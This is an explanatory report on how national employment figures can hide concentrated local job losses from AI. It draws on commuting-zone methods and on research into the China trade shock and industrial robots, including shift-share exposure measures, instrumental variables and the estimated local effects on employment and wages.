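# Detecting local job losses from AI that national figures hide

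## How can national job figures hide heavy local losses?

Most people follow the job market through two national numbers, how many jobs employers added last month and what share of the labor force is out of work and looking for it. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026 and the unemployment rate fell to 4.0%. A national total can stay the same when gains in some regions or occupations offset large losses in others. A region can lose one job in 25, or an occupation can stop hiring young people, in a year when total employment does not change.

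Economists learned to look for such losses by studying two earlier shocks, competition from Chinese imports and the later spread of industrial robots. Both cut employment in places that specialized in the affected industries, and researchers found the damage by comparing local labor markets. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same problem for different workers. Systems that draft text, write software and answer customers' questions may take over work that is concentrated in certain occupations, in certain cities, or among people early in their careers.

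"Local" here means any small part of the labor market, whether a place, an occupation, an industry, an age group, or some combination of these.

### The commuting zone

The standard geographic unit in American research is the commuting zone, a group of counties where most residents both live and work. The USDA Economic Research Service's data set *Commuting Zones and Labor Market Areas* sorts the 3,222 counties and county equivalents of the United States and Puerto Rico into 598 zones for 2020.

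The sorting starts from survey estimates of how many people live in one county and work in another. For every pair of counties, A and B, analysts calculate the strength of the commuting link:

link = (commuters from A to B + commuters from B to A) ÷ (resident workers in the smaller county)

Suppose a rural county has 10,000 resident workers and its neighbor has 100,000. If 1,500 people commute from the rural county to the larger one and 500 go the other way, the link between them is those 2,000 commuters divided by the smaller workforce, or 0.20. Dividing by the larger workforce would give only 0.02, and small counties would rarely be grouped with the places where their residents work.

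An algorithm then merges the two most strongly linked counties in the country, treats them as a single unit, recalculates the average links, and merges the next most strongly linked pair. It stops when no two remaining units have an average link above about 0.023. This cutoff is low and weakly justified. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, researchers picked it because it came closest to reproducing the zones the agency had drawn for 1990, and the original threshold had no documented reason beyond seeming sensible at the time. The procedure can also group counties that are far apart. A preliminary 2020 version put San Diego County in a zone with three counties near Lake Tahoe, about nine hours away by car. The final version requires every zone to be one contiguous block.

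States are too coarse a unit for detecting local job losses. In *The China Syndrome*, a study of Chinese import competition, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) found that in the 1990s California had three large commuting zones in the most exposed quarter of the country (San Jose, San Diego and Los Angeles) and two in the least exposed quarter (Sacramento and Fresno). A statewide average would hide this difference. State lines also cut through labor markets, which Tolbert and Sizer (1996) warned in *U.S. Commuting Zones and Labor Market Areas* could seriously distort the measurements.

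Counties, by contrast, can be too small to capture a whole loss. When an office closes in one county, many of the people who lose their jobs live in the next one. Social Explorer (2026), a data vendor, scores places by how readily AI applies to the jobs of the people who live or work there. It ranks Manhattan high when it counts people where they work and the Bronx low when it counts them where they live. A commuting zone usually includes both people's homes and their workplaces. Metropolitan areas do too, but they leave out the most rural places, which make up 61% of counties by the USDA Economic Research Service's count, while commuting zones cover the whole country.

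Commuting zones only approximate real labor markets, which overlap. Someone living between two cities may look for work in both. The boundaries also change from one census to the next, so studies use different sets. Tolbert and Sizer drew 741 zones from 1990 commuting data, and Autor and colleagues used the 722 that cover the mainland United States.

### How a loss disappears into an average

In a hypothetical country of 100 commuting zones with one million workers each, five zones lose 4% of their jobs over a year and the other 95 gain about 0.21%.

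| | Jobs at the start | Change per zone | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 losing zones | 5,000,000 | −40,000 | −200,000 |
| 95 growing zones | 95,000,000 | about +2,105 | +200,000 |
| Whole country | 100,000,000 | | 0 |

If five of a country's 100 labor markets each lost 40,000 jobs and the other 95 each gained about 2,100, the national total would barely change. Gains that small could easily go unnoticed.

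Suppose instead that the 95 zones had not grown at all. The country would then be down 200,000 jobs, or 0.2%, and even that would be hard to spot. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025), the federal agency that counts jobs and unemployment, surveys households every month. In November 2025, a short-run change in the number of employed people had to exceed about 915,000 to be statistically significant, meaning unlikely to come from sampling chance. The bureau's separate survey of employers gives a steadier job count, but its first estimates are also revised. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), a running table of the bureau's figures, shows that the bureau cut its estimate of job growth in September 2026 from 60,000 to 3,000.

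The same arithmetic applies when workers are grouped by occupation and age. Suppose an occupation employs two million of the same 100 million workers, and 200,000 of those two million are between 22 and 25. Employers cut the young group by 20%, or 40,000 jobs, and hire 40,000 more people over 25. Employment in the older group rises by 2.2%, while total employment in both the occupation and the country stays flat.

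This second loss is harder to find than the first. If the occupation is spread evenly across the 100 zones, each zone has 400 fewer young workers in the occupation and 400 more older ones, so comparing zones doesn't reveal the loss. Comparing occupations doesn't reveal it either. Only a table that breaks down occupations by age would show that a fifth of the young workers' jobs have gone. Even without the offsetting hires, the loss would be smaller than that revision to September's job growth.

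### Net and gross change

Both examples depend on the difference between net and gross change. Gross job losses are all the jobs that disappear at employers that shrink or close. Gross job gains are all the jobs added at employers that open or expand. Net change, the monthly headline figure, is gains minus losses.

Gross job flows are far larger than the net change. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics*, private-sector workplaces added 7,381,000 jobs and shed 7,293,000 in the first quarter of 2026, for a net gain of 88,000. They shed about 83 jobs for every job of net growth. Most of this turnover is ordinary, as when some restaurants close and others open, or a builder finishes one project and hires for the next. But a loss of 200,000 jobs in five zones would be less than 3% of the gross losses in a single quarter, and nobody could pick it out of the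 national series.

Even the gross figures miss some job gains and losses. They compare each workplace's total headcount at the start and end of the quarter, so they show no gain or loss when an insurer drops ten claims clerks and adds ten software engineers at the same office.

Displacement, the loss of work to technology or imports, is one part of gross job losses. It can happen through layoffs or through jobs that employers never fill. Most lost jobs are not displacement in this sense, and a country can have a lot of displacement without a net loss of jobs if enough new work appears. This possibility is the usual reason for optimism about new technology, and it may well hold for AI. Even then, a stable national total would not show what happened to the people who lost their jobs.

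### Who gets the new jobs

Workers who lose their jobs may not be able to get the new ones that keep the national total flat. Those jobs may be hundreds of miles away, require different training, or go to recent college graduates. A flat total is a fair summary of how people are doing when the workers who lost jobs soon get the new ones, as when a clerk finds similar work within a few weeks and ends up roughly as well off as before.

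If every zone in the first example has 1.25 million working-age residents, the employment-to-population ratio, the share of working-age people who have a job, starts at 80% everywhere. If nobody moves, it falls to 76.8% in the five losing zones and rises to about 80.2% in the rest, while the national ratio stays at 80%. Yet 200,000 people have lost a whole paycheck, and because they live close together, local shops and services lose customers too. The 200,000 people who gained jobs elsewhere are better off, but their gains don't help those who lost theirs, and a policymaker who sees only the national figure has no reason to send help anywhere.

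Suppose everyone who lost a job moves to one of the growing zones. The working-age population of each losing zone then falls to 1.21 million, and its ratio is 79.3%, close to where it began. Migration would reduce the harm but also remove most of the evidence of it.

In practice, few people seem to move after local job losses. Autor and colleagues summarize earlier research on American cities and states, which found that workers respond slowly and incompletely, and that those without a college education move least. Their own analysis detected no significant change in population in the commuting zones that Chinese imports hit hard. But that evidence comes largely from factory towns, and some of the occupations most exposed to AI employ mainly graduates. If graduates who lose work move away more readily, AI losses could become invisible in commuting-zone data faster than the manufacturing losses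 did, even though the people affected had to move or take a worse job.

### Layoffs, missing hires and people who stop looking

Job losses in a cell can take three forms, which affect the unemployment rate to different degrees. The rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labor force, which is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. People without jobs count as unemployed only while they are looking for work.

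Layoffs are the form of job loss that most people picture, and the unemployment rate usually includes them. A laid-off worker who starts applying for jobs is counted as unemployed, but one who quickly takes a worse job at lower pay is no longer counted.

Jobs can also disappear without layoffs when employers stop replacing people who leave. Suppose 300 of a call center's 1,000 staff quit or retire each year. If the company installs an AI system and stops replacing them, it will have 700 staff after a year without laying anyone off. This hurts the 300 people who would have been hired, who are hard to identify and perhaps don't know themselves that they lost out. The unemployment rate will count some of them as unemployed, but not those who wait tables or stay in school another year. These losses fall mostly on people entering an occupation, which is one reason age matters so much in looking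 for them.

The unemployment rate doesn't count the third form, people leaving the labor force, and it falls when unemployed people stop looking for work. In a labor force of one million with 50,000 unemployed, the rate is 5%. If 10,000 of the unemployed stop looking, 40,000 remain in a labor force of 990,000, and the rate falls to 4.04% although nobody has found work.

The national unemployment rate fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, according to Money Tracker Daily. But the participation rate, the share of people aged 16 and over who are in the labor force, also fell, from 62.5% to 61.8%, and the labor force shrank by about a million people. The employment-to-population ratio, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job, was 59.6% in November 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and 59.3% a year later. That drop is within the survey's margin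 of error, so the ratio is most safely read as flat or slightly down, even though the unemployment rate improved.

These figures don't show why people left. Retirement, lower immigration, longer schooling and discouragement would all lower participation, and nothing in the totals identifies AI as a cause. The bureau's headline ratio also counts everyone aged 16 and over, including retirees, so it gradually falls as the population ages. For that reason, researchers comparing places often restrict it to people aged 16 to 64.

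Economists also disagreed about the November numbers. Rainey quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who called the report "awesomely strong", and Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union, who described a country stuck in a "low hire, low fire" situation. If Long is right, layoff figures will stay low, and any displacement that happens through reduced hiring will be especially easy to miss.

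### What detection needs

Detecting losses like these requires detailed data, a credible comparison and early signs. The data have to show zone, occupation and age group together, because tables that list each separately can hide a loss in one combination. They also have to cover many people. A household survey too small to confirm a national change of half a million jobs is of little use for measuring job losses among 22-year-old programmers in Denver.

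Cells shrink for many reasons. A housing slump or a large employer's bad business decision might explain that year's losses in the five zones. To credibly attribute the losses to AI, a researcher needs to compare the zones with similar places or groups that AI affected less, to estimate what would have happened without it.

Early signs matter because careful studies are slow. Autor and colleagues traced the effects of Chinese imports from 1990 to 2007 and published their results in 2013, when many of the affected factories had been shut for a decade. A fall in job openings or a rise in first-time claims for unemployment insurance can show up within weeks or months. These signals are less reliable than a finished study, and some will be false alarms.

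## What did import competition from China do to local labor markets?

China opened its economy to foreign trade and investment in the early 1990s and joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. After adjusting for inflation, US imports from China rose from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, while US exports to China reached only $57 billion. Over the same years, the share of working-age Americans with a manufacturing job fell from 12.6% to 8.4%.

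These national figures can't show whether the imports caused the job losses. Automation or weak demand could have closed the same factories, and there is no version of the country without the imports to compare against. In their 2013 paper, Autor and colleagues compared local areas instead. Chinese competition hit some industries much harder than others. By 2007 China supplied more than 40% of US imports of luggage, of toys and games, and of rubber and plastic footwear. If imports were the cause, commuting zones that specialized in such goods should have lost more jobs than other zones.

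### Measuring a place's exposure

Exposure is how open a job, industry or place is to a shock, not how many jobs were lost. Nobody records which commuting zones compete with a given Chinese import, so Autor and colleagues estimated each zone's exposure from national imports and local employment.

They started with the growth in US imports from China in each of 397 manufacturing industries. They divided each industry's import growth among 722 commuting zones, in proportion to each zone's share of the industry's American workers at the start of the period. Then they added up the imports assigned to each zone and divided by the number of people working there in any industry:

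exposure of zone i = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ ÷ Lⱼ) × (ΔMⱼ ÷ Lᵢ)

Lᵢⱼ is the number of workers in industry j in zone i, Lⱼ is the number of workers in that industry nationwide, ΔMⱼ is the growth in US imports from China in that industry, and Lᵢ is total employment in the zone. Σⱼ is the sum over all industries.

Suppose furniture imports from China grow by $2 billion and the US furniture industry employs 100,000 people. A zone with 5,000 furniture workers has 5% of the industry, so the formula assigns it $100 million of the new imports. If 50,000 people work in the zone, its exposure rises by $2,000 per worker. A second zone of the same size, with 5,000 people in cement plants that face little Chinese competition, would have almost no exposure, even though the same share of its workers are in manufacturing.

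Economists call this a shift-share measure because it combines national changes by industry (the shifts) with the mix of industries a place started with (the shares). The size of a zone's manufacturing sector explained less than a quarter of the differences in exposure, and the rest came from what its factories made. The researchers could therefore compare zones that had manufacturing sectors of the same size but different exposure.

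In the median zone, exposure to Chinese imports rose by $890 per worker in the 1990s and by $2,110 per worker between 2000 and 2007, both scaled to ten years. Among the largest zones, San Jose and Providence were the most exposed, and Washington, New Orleans and Orlando the least. These figures estimate the competitive pressure on each zone rather than the value of goods delivered there, since the imports went to shops and warehouses all over the country.

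### Separating Chinese supply from American demand

Imports can also rise for reasons unrelated to China. If Americans want more phones, phone imports rise, and American phone makers may hire more people too. Because of this effect, a simple comparison would understate the damage from competition.

To deal with this, Autor and colleagues used an instrument, a source of variation that affects exposure but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Their instrument was the growth of Chinese exports to eight other high-income countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. If Chinese furniture sales rise sharply in Denmark and Japan at the same time as in the United States, the likely cause is in China, such as more productive factories or lower trade barriers.

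They rebuilt the exposure formula with those countries' imports in place of American ones. They also used employment figures from ten years earlier, because firms that expected Chinese competition might already have begun cutting jobs. Then they estimated the effect on local outcomes using only the part of American exposure that this second measure predicted. It predicted American exposure well, with each $1,000 of predicted exposure corresponding to about $815 of actual exposure.

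An extra $1,000 of exposure per worker lowered the share of working-age people in manufacturing by an estimated 0.17 percentage points in the simple comparison and 0.60 points with the instrument.

The instrument would understate the effect if demand in rich countries moved together, as it probably did for computers. When the researchers dropped computers, the estimate rose to 0.68 points. A harder problem is that American industries may have declined for reasons unrelated to China. If US furniture makers became less competitive, both Americans and Danes would buy more Chinese furniture. Autor and colleagues could not rule this out, but they pointed out that productivity in Chinese manufacturing grew by 8.0% a year from 1998 to 2007, compared with 3.9% in the United States, which makes China the more likely source of the surge in imports.

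In the 1970s, manufacturing employment did better in the places later hit by Chinese import competition than it did elsewhere. In the 1980s it did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. These places' later job losses are therefore unlikely to be the continuation of a long local decline.

### Effects on jobs, wages and benefits

The table gives Autor and colleagues' estimates of the effects of an extra $1,000 of import exposure per worker over ten years. The estimates adjust for differences between zones in region, education, immigration, women's employment, the size of manufacturing, and the share of jobs that computers or offshoring might replace.

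| Outcome in the commuting zone | Change |
|---|---|
| Share of working-age people employed in manufacturing | −0.60 points |
| Share employed outside manufacturing | −0.18 points (not significant) |
| Share unemployed | +0.22 points |
| Share neither working nor looking for work | +0.55 points |
| Average weekly wage, all workers | −0.76% |
| Average weekly wage in manufacturing | +0.15% (not significant) |
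| Average weekly wage outside manufacturing | −0.76% |
| Government benefits per resident, per year | +$58 |
| Household wage income per working-age adult, per year | −$549 |

Other local employers did not absorb the workers who lost factory jobs. The share of working-age people with any job fell by 0.77 percentage points, more than the share with manufacturing jobs. About three-quarters of that drop came from people leaving the labor force. The unemployment rate doesn't count them, so it missed most of the decline.

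Wages fell among workers outside manufacturing, who had never competed with Chinese factories. This fits a local slump, in which laid-off workers look for jobs in shops and warehouses while their neighbors spend less. Average factory wages didn't fall, but that may be because the lowest-paid workers lost their jobs first and dropped out of the average.

The employment-to-population ratio fell more among people without any college education (1.11 points) than among people with at least some college (0.42 points).

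Government benefits replaced only a small part of the lost income. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the program for workers who lose their jobs to imports, paid an extra 23 cents per resident, while federal disability insurance paid an extra $8.40. The researchers estimate that about a tenth of the people who lost employment ended up on disability benefits, which most recipients keep until they retire or die.

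Between 2000 and 2007, a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure received about $1,000 more in imports per worker than a zone at the 25th percentile, and its manufacturing workforce shrank by an additional 4.5%.

### How much of the national decline came from China

The best-known claim from the 2013 paper is that Chinese competition explains a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. Average exposure to Chinese imports rose by $1,140 per worker in the 1990s and by another $1,839 from 2000 to 2007. Multiplying these increases by 0.60 points per $1,000 gives losses of 0.68 and 1.10 points in the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs. The actual declines were 2.07 and 2.00 points, so by this calculation imports would account for 44% of the total.

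Autor and colleagues thought this estimate was too high, because some of the growth in imports came from American demand, which does less harm to American factories. They estimated that 48% of the variation in exposure came from Chinese supply and scaled their result down accordingly. This gives 26% for 2000 to 2007 and 21% for the whole 17 years, or about 1.5 million fewer manufacturing jobs over the full period. "One-quarter" is a rounded version of these conservative figures.

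The calculation extrapolates from differences between places to the whole country, so it leaves out any effect that all places shared. The researchers thought a real national loss was plausible because the United States imported far more from China than it exported there.

### The harm outlasted the shock

Chinese imports were still growing when the 2013 data ended, so nobody could tell whether exposed places would recover. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) followed the same zones to 2019.

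China's share of US manufacturing imports barely grew after 2010, from 23.4% that year to 23.6% in 2018. Production had not simply moved to nearby countries either, since the share from low-income Southeast Asian countries rose only from 2.6% to 3.8%. Any damage that remained in 2019 was therefore left over from the earlier surge in Chinese imports.

This time they measured exposure as the growth of Chinese imports relative to the size of the US market for each good, again weighted by each zone's industries. A one-point rise in this measure reduced the manufacturing employment ratio by 1.45 points by 2007, 1.90 points by 2015 and 1.79 points by 2019. The losses kept growing for about five years after the shock leveled off, then barely shrank.

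The average zone's exposure rose by 0.89 points per decade, which implies that the manufacturing employment ratio fell by 1.59 points by 2019 in the government's job counts and by 1.49 points in household survey data. The paper's main result is the midpoint, a fall of 1.54 points, or 55% of the actual decline. The paper estimates that 86% of this loss turned into lower overall employment. That figure is the midpoint of 97% in the job counts and 74% in the household data, so it is uncertain how much other jobs offset the loss.

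Recovery depended heavily on education. North Hickory and Raleigh-Cary, both in North Carolina, were among the most exposed 5% of zones. In 2000, 43% of working-age people in North Hickory had manufacturing jobs and 16% had a bachelor's degree, compared with 17% and 34% in Raleigh-Cary. Across the country, overall employment ratios stayed depressed in exposed zones with few graduates. They eventually rose in exposed zones with many graduates, partly because people left. A one-point rise in import exposure reduced the working-age population of those better-educated zones by about 9% by 2019.

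Local labor markets can also recover slowly from shocks other than trade. Autor, Dorn and Hanson also studied the decline of coal mining, which began around 1980. Places that depended on coal still had lower employment ratios 26 years later, and their populations did not shrink noticeably until after 2000. The average effect across the country was far smaller than that of Chinese imports because relatively few zones mined coal.

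### Places recovered, but many workers did not

A place can recover when new people take new jobs, even if the workers who lost the old ones remain worse off. Researchers have to follow individuals to tell these outcomes apart. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) does this with earnings records that states collect for unemployment insurance, linked to census and tax data. The records cover workers aged 18 to 64 in 43 states from 2000 to 2019.

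The next table shows their estimates for a zone whose exposure was one standard deviation (a typical amount) above average, compared with an average zone. The job figures are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000.

| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment-to-population ratio, in points | −1.4 | about −1 (not significant) |

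The loss of 1.4% amounts to about one manufacturing worker in seven. By 2019, total employment in exposed places had more than recovered, but a smaller share of their residents seemed to be working. This can happen when the population grows faster than employment. Suppose 70,000 of a zone's 100,000 working-age people have jobs. If the zone gains 2,100 jobs and 5,000 working-age people, its employment ratio falls from 70% to 68.7%.

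The population estimates are the weakest part of this account. The 2025 study found that the working-age population of exposed zones grew by an extra 5%, or 3% after adjusting for earlier population patterns, while the 2021 paper found small declines. The two studies used different control variables, and their disagreement makes it hard to know how much of the job recovery came from having more residents. The estimate of the remaining gap in the employment ratio in 2019 was also too imprecise to rule out a full recovery.

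The evidence about who got the new jobs is clearer. More than half of the added jobs were in health care and education, followed by shops, restaurants and hotels. College graduates accounted for over 95% of the net gain and women for nearly three-quarters. Most of the net gain was in jobs paying in the bottom third of the national earnings distribution. U.S.-born white and Black Americans without a college degree lost jobs on net.

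Few of the new jobs went to former factory workers. Moves from manufacturing into other local jobs account for less than 15% of the fall in manufacturing employment and less than 6% of the growth in those other jobs. The recovery came almost entirely from people who had been too young to work in 2000 and from immigrants in their first recorded US job.

Manufacturing employment shrank over the long run mainly because fewer young people entered the industry, especially white men born in the United States who had not been to college. Counting only layoffs would therefore have missed many of the lost jobs.

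People employed in manufacturing in 2000 were more likely to end up out of work or in lower-paid jobs. On average they did not recover their lost earnings, though most stayed in the labor force and, as Autor and colleagues put it, aged "in place". They also became less likely to take a job in another commuting zone, the opposite of what economists had long assumed. Possible reasons are family ties, a lack of money, falling local living costs and a lack of better places to go, but the data can't show which mattered most.

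### Objections to the findings

Critics have argued that exposed places gained enough service jobs to make up for the lost factory jobs. In 2019 Nicholas Bloom and co-authors reported that employment outside manufacturing grew more in zones facing more Chinese competition. Autor and colleagues replied in 2021 that they did not find such increases on average, though they confirmed that better-educated zones recovered and less-educated ones did not. In later research they came much closer to Bloom's position on the number of jobs. But the new jobs did less to make up for the losses of the factory workers themselves, because they came late, usually paid less and mostly went to other people.

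Another objection is that cheap Chinese parts lower costs for American manufacturers, who may then hire more people. Autor and colleagues tested this in their 2013 paper by subtracting imported parts and materials from their measure. The effect on manufacturing employment fell from 0.60 to 0.49 points and remained statistically significant. The estimated declines in wages outside manufacturing and in household wage income also shrank, and they were no longer significant. The finding about factory jobs holds up better against this objection than the findings about the wider local economy.

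In the United States, Acemoglu and co-authors found that employment fell in industries that sold to manufacturers facing Chinese competition and changed little in industries that bought from those manufacturers. In Japan, according to studies that Autor and colleagues reviewed, areas specialized in industries with fast-growing Chinese imports gained jobs, because their firms used Chinese parts and exported more. The harm found in American local labor markets was therefore not an inevitable result of trade with China.

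Cheaper goods also benefit everyone who buys them. In economic models, the average gain to Americans from the China shock is around 0.2% of real income, but a study by Jaravel and Sager found much larger price cuts, which imply that consumer prices fell about 1.25%.

Autor and colleagues weighed these benefits against the local income losses. They estimated that with a gain of 0.22%, 223 commuting zones, home to about a third of the population, still came out behind. With the larger price cuts, 82 zones did, home to 6.3% of the population. Both counts assume that the average zone's income was unchanged apart from prices, which a comparison between zones can't verify, and they rely on an income estimate that is only marginally significant. Consumer gains may well exceed the losses for the country as a whole, but it would take enormous price cuts to make up for the losses in the worst-hit places.

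Comparing the few million jobs lost to Chinese imports with the millions the economy creates and destroys every year understates the harm. Ordinary turnover is spread across the country, but these losses were concentrated in certain places. Workers lost their jobs when many of their neighbors were losing theirs too, which made it harder to find another.

### How long the harm went unnoticed

National statistics clearly showed the decline in manufacturing, but the damage to particular places was much harder to see. Between 2001 and 2019, the number of wage and salary jobs per 100 working-age Americans rose by 0.19, so the country as a whole seemed unharmed. In the worst-performing tenth of commuting zones, the same ratio fell by 3 to 7 points relative to the average. Imports were only one cause of these differences, but many of the worst-performing zones were also those hit hardest by Chinese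 competition.

Most economists did not expect local damage on this scale. In 1991 low-income countries supplied only 9% of US manufacturing imports, and standard theory assumed that workers would move between industries and regions. If they did, a furniture factory closing in North Carolina would slightly lower the pay of less-educated workers everywhere. Researchers therefore looked for harm in national wage data, where they found modest effects.

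Some earlier research had given reason to worry. Studies in the 1990s found that workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs often had permanently lower earnings, and that import competition in durable goods had hurt particular cities. In 2006 Bernard, Jensen and Schott showed that American factories facing more competition from low-wage countries grew more slowly and were more likely to close. None of these studies measured how Chinese imports were affecting whole communities.

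Researchers also had to wait for data. Autor and colleagues took their local employment figures from the 1990 and 2000 censuses and from surveys pooled over 2006 to 2008 to get large enough samples. By the time they published, the import surge had leveled off, and people in the affected towns had presumably known about the job losses for years. Evidence that the harm had lasted came in 2021, and the study that followed the workers themselves to 2019 came out in 2025.

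## What did industrial robots do to local labor markets?

While imports from China were rising, American factories were installing industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counts a machine as a robot if it works automatically and can be reprogrammed for different jobs, such as welding, painting, assembling or packing. Looms and cranes don't count, because each does a single job or needs an operator. Between 1993 and 2007, American employers added about one robot for every thousand workers.

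Robots are a closer precedent for AI than imports are. Imports replace a factory's product and may close the factory, while robots take over some of the work in a factory that stays open and may sell more than before. It therefore isn't obvious in advance whether robots will reduce employment.

### How robots can cut or add jobs

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) model each industry as completing a fixed set of tasks. Workers can do all of them and robots can do some. Better technology lets robots do more of the tasks, and workers lose those tasks (the displacement effect). But production also becomes cheaper, which raises incomes and spending, so firms need more people for the tasks robots can't do (the productivity effect). Industries that automate also grow at the expense of others, which moves some jobs between industries.

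If robots take over ten of 100 equally costly tasks that workers do in a factory, and do them at 30% lower cost, the total cost falls by only 3%, while the factory needs 10% fewer workers for each unit it makes. It would have to sell 11% more to keep everyone employed, and a 3% saving is unlikely to increase sales that much. In the model, automation therefore reduces employment and wages when it saves little money, but can raise them when it saves a lot.

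Unlike investment in robots, giving workers more or better equipment without taking over any of their tasks always raises employment and wages in the model. Consistent with this, Acemoglu and Restrepo found no job losses from local exposure to growth in computers or in equipment generally.

### Measuring exposure to robots

Nobody counts robots by commuting zone, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated each zone's exposure from national robot adoption and local employment, much as Autor and colleagues had done with imports. They first calculated how far robots had spread in each of 19 industries:

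spread in industry j = (ΔRⱼ ÷ Lⱼ) − gⱼ × (Rⱼ ÷ Lⱼ)

Rⱼ is the number of robots in the industry at the start, ΔRⱼ is the number it added, Lⱼ is its number of workers at the start, and gⱼ is the growth of its output. They then averaged across industries, weighting each one by its share of the zone's workers:

exposure of zone i = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ ÷ Lᵢ) × (spread in industry j)

The growth term subtracts the robots that an industry buys only because it is expanding. Suppose an industry with 100,000 workers goes from 500 robots to 1,500 while its output grows by 20%. It has added ten robots per thousand workers. Growth alone would have added one (20% of the original five per thousand), so the spread is nine. If a tenth of a zone's workers are in this industry and its other industries use no robots, the zone's exposure is 0.9. In practice the correction changes little, because most industries had few robots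 in 1993.

American firms may also install robots for reasons that affect employment directly. Carmakers might automate because their unions won higher wages, and a recession in Detroit would change both hiring and robot purchases there. To isolate adoption driven by better technology, Acemoglu and Restrepo used robot adoption in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were all ahead of the United States in robotics, as their instrument. They left out Germany because it was so far ahead that its experience might not apply to American factories. They also used each zone's mix of industries in 1970, before modern robots could have influenced it.

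The European figures also filled a gap, since the federation's American data are not broken down by industry before 2004. Another weakness of the data is that about 30% of robots were not assigned to an industry, so the researchers had to divide them among industries in proportion to the robots that were.

To check whether exposed zones were already in decline, they compared exposure after 1993 with changes in employment and wages between 1970 and 1990. In their main version, the link with earlier changes in employment was almost exactly zero. But in two variants, an extra robot per thousand workers went with an earlier fall in the employment ratio, of 0.16 percentage points when they dropped the ten most exposed zones and 0.22 points when they gave small and large zones equal weight. Neither figure is statistically significant, but 0.22 is about two-fifths of the matching estimate for the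 robot era. Controlling for the earlier changes did not shrink the main results, which is better evidence that an old decline doesn't explain them.

### Local losses

One more robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages by 0.77%, compared with other zones. The ratio excludes the self-employed and government workers. The loss comes to about six jobs per robot. The researchers estimate that a robot does the work of roughly three people in the tasks it takes over. The rest of the loss came from local businesses whose customers had less to spend.

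About three-quarters of the people who were no longer employed had left the labor force, as in the places hit by Chinese imports, so the unemployment rate again did not reflect most of the loss. The effect of robots on population was small and uncertain.

Over the same period, Chinese imports lowered the average zone's employment ratio by about one point, two and a half times as much as robots did. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the robot study to 2014, the employment effect shrank to 0.25 points and the wage effect grew to 1.13%. They suggest that some jobs may have returned as local pay fell.

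### Which workers and industries lost

The direct job losses were in the manufacturing industries that used the most robots: cars, plastics and chemicals, metals, electronics, and food and drink. Employment in other manufacturing industries did not change significantly. But manufacturing accounted for only about a third of all the jobs lost. Most of the rest were in construction, shops and personal services, which use few robots.

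Factory job losses fell mainly on machinists, assemblers, welders and material handlers. No other group of occupations gained enough jobs to make up for this. Men's employment ratio fell by 0.57 points and women's by 0.34. Men lost mostly factory jobs, while women lost more jobs outside manufacturing. Employment fell at every level of education up to a bachelor's degree, and people with a master's degree or doctorate did not gain. Wages fell significantly only in roughly the bottom third of the pay distribution.

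The car industry strongly influences these results. It used 38% of all industrial robots, and the share of workers who make cars explains 67% of the differences in exposure between zones. Anything else that hurt car towns in these years, such as carmakers losing market share, could look like an effect of robots.

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested whether the job losses depended on car making alone by estimating the effect of its robots separately from those in other industries. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment ratio by 0.46 percentage points in car making and 0.37 in other industries, a difference well within the margin of error. Dropping the ten most exposed zones, which included Detroit, Lansing and Saginaw, made the estimated loss larger. The employment result therefore doesn't depend on cars alone. The estimates for other industries are much less precise, though,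 and in some versions the wage effect outside car making is not statistically significant.

### From local losses to a national figure

Like the import estimates, these leave out any effect that all zones share. Robots in Ohio make car parts cheaper for buyers in Texas, and some of the profits go to shareholders in California. Adding up the local losses would ignore these gains and overstate the damage.

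Acemoglu and Restrepo included trade between zones in their model. They took most of the model's numbers from other research, such as the 30% cost saving, the three workers per robot, and how readily buyers switch between goods made in different places. The two unknowns were how strongly people's willingness to work depends on wages, and how quickly robot services become more expensive as a zone uses more of them. They solved for the values that would reproduce the local losses of 0.39 points and 0.77%, then calculated what would happen if robots spread through the whole country.

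"Robots and Jobs" (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) finds that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment-to-population ratio by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. That is about 3.3 jobs lost per robot, or 400,000 in total.

The national figure is much less certain than the local one, as the researchers point out. It barely changed when they made reasonable adjustments to the borrowed numbers, but every version relied on the same model. The model implies a 136% increase in robot use, close to the actual 139%, which counts in its favor.

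In an earlier working paper with the same title, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) gave ranges instead, with the employment ratio falling by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25% to 0.5%. The ranges reflect a choice about which losses to count, not margins of error. The higher figures count all the jobs lost in exposed zones, after allowing for trade. The lower ones count only losses in the industries that used the most robots, assuming that something else, such as weaker local spending, caused the others. In a column on the working paper, *Robots and jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017), they converted the range to 360,000 to 670,000 lost jobs. The published figure is near the bottom of that range.

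### Germany adjusted differently

Robots did not reduce total employment in Germany, even though German industry uses far more robots per worker than American industry. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) compared 402 German counties between 1994 and 2014 in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*. They measured exposure in a similar way and used robot adoption in seven other European countries as an instrument for it. In the average county, exposure rose by about 4.6 robots per thousand workers.

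Their estimates of the effect on total employment range from a fall of 0.08% to a rise of 0.07% for each extra robot per thousand workers, and none is statistically significant. They are still precise enough to suggest a smaller loss than in the American estimate. Even at the pessimistic end of the margin of error, the loss would be about a third of a percent, compared with roughly 1% in the American estimate.

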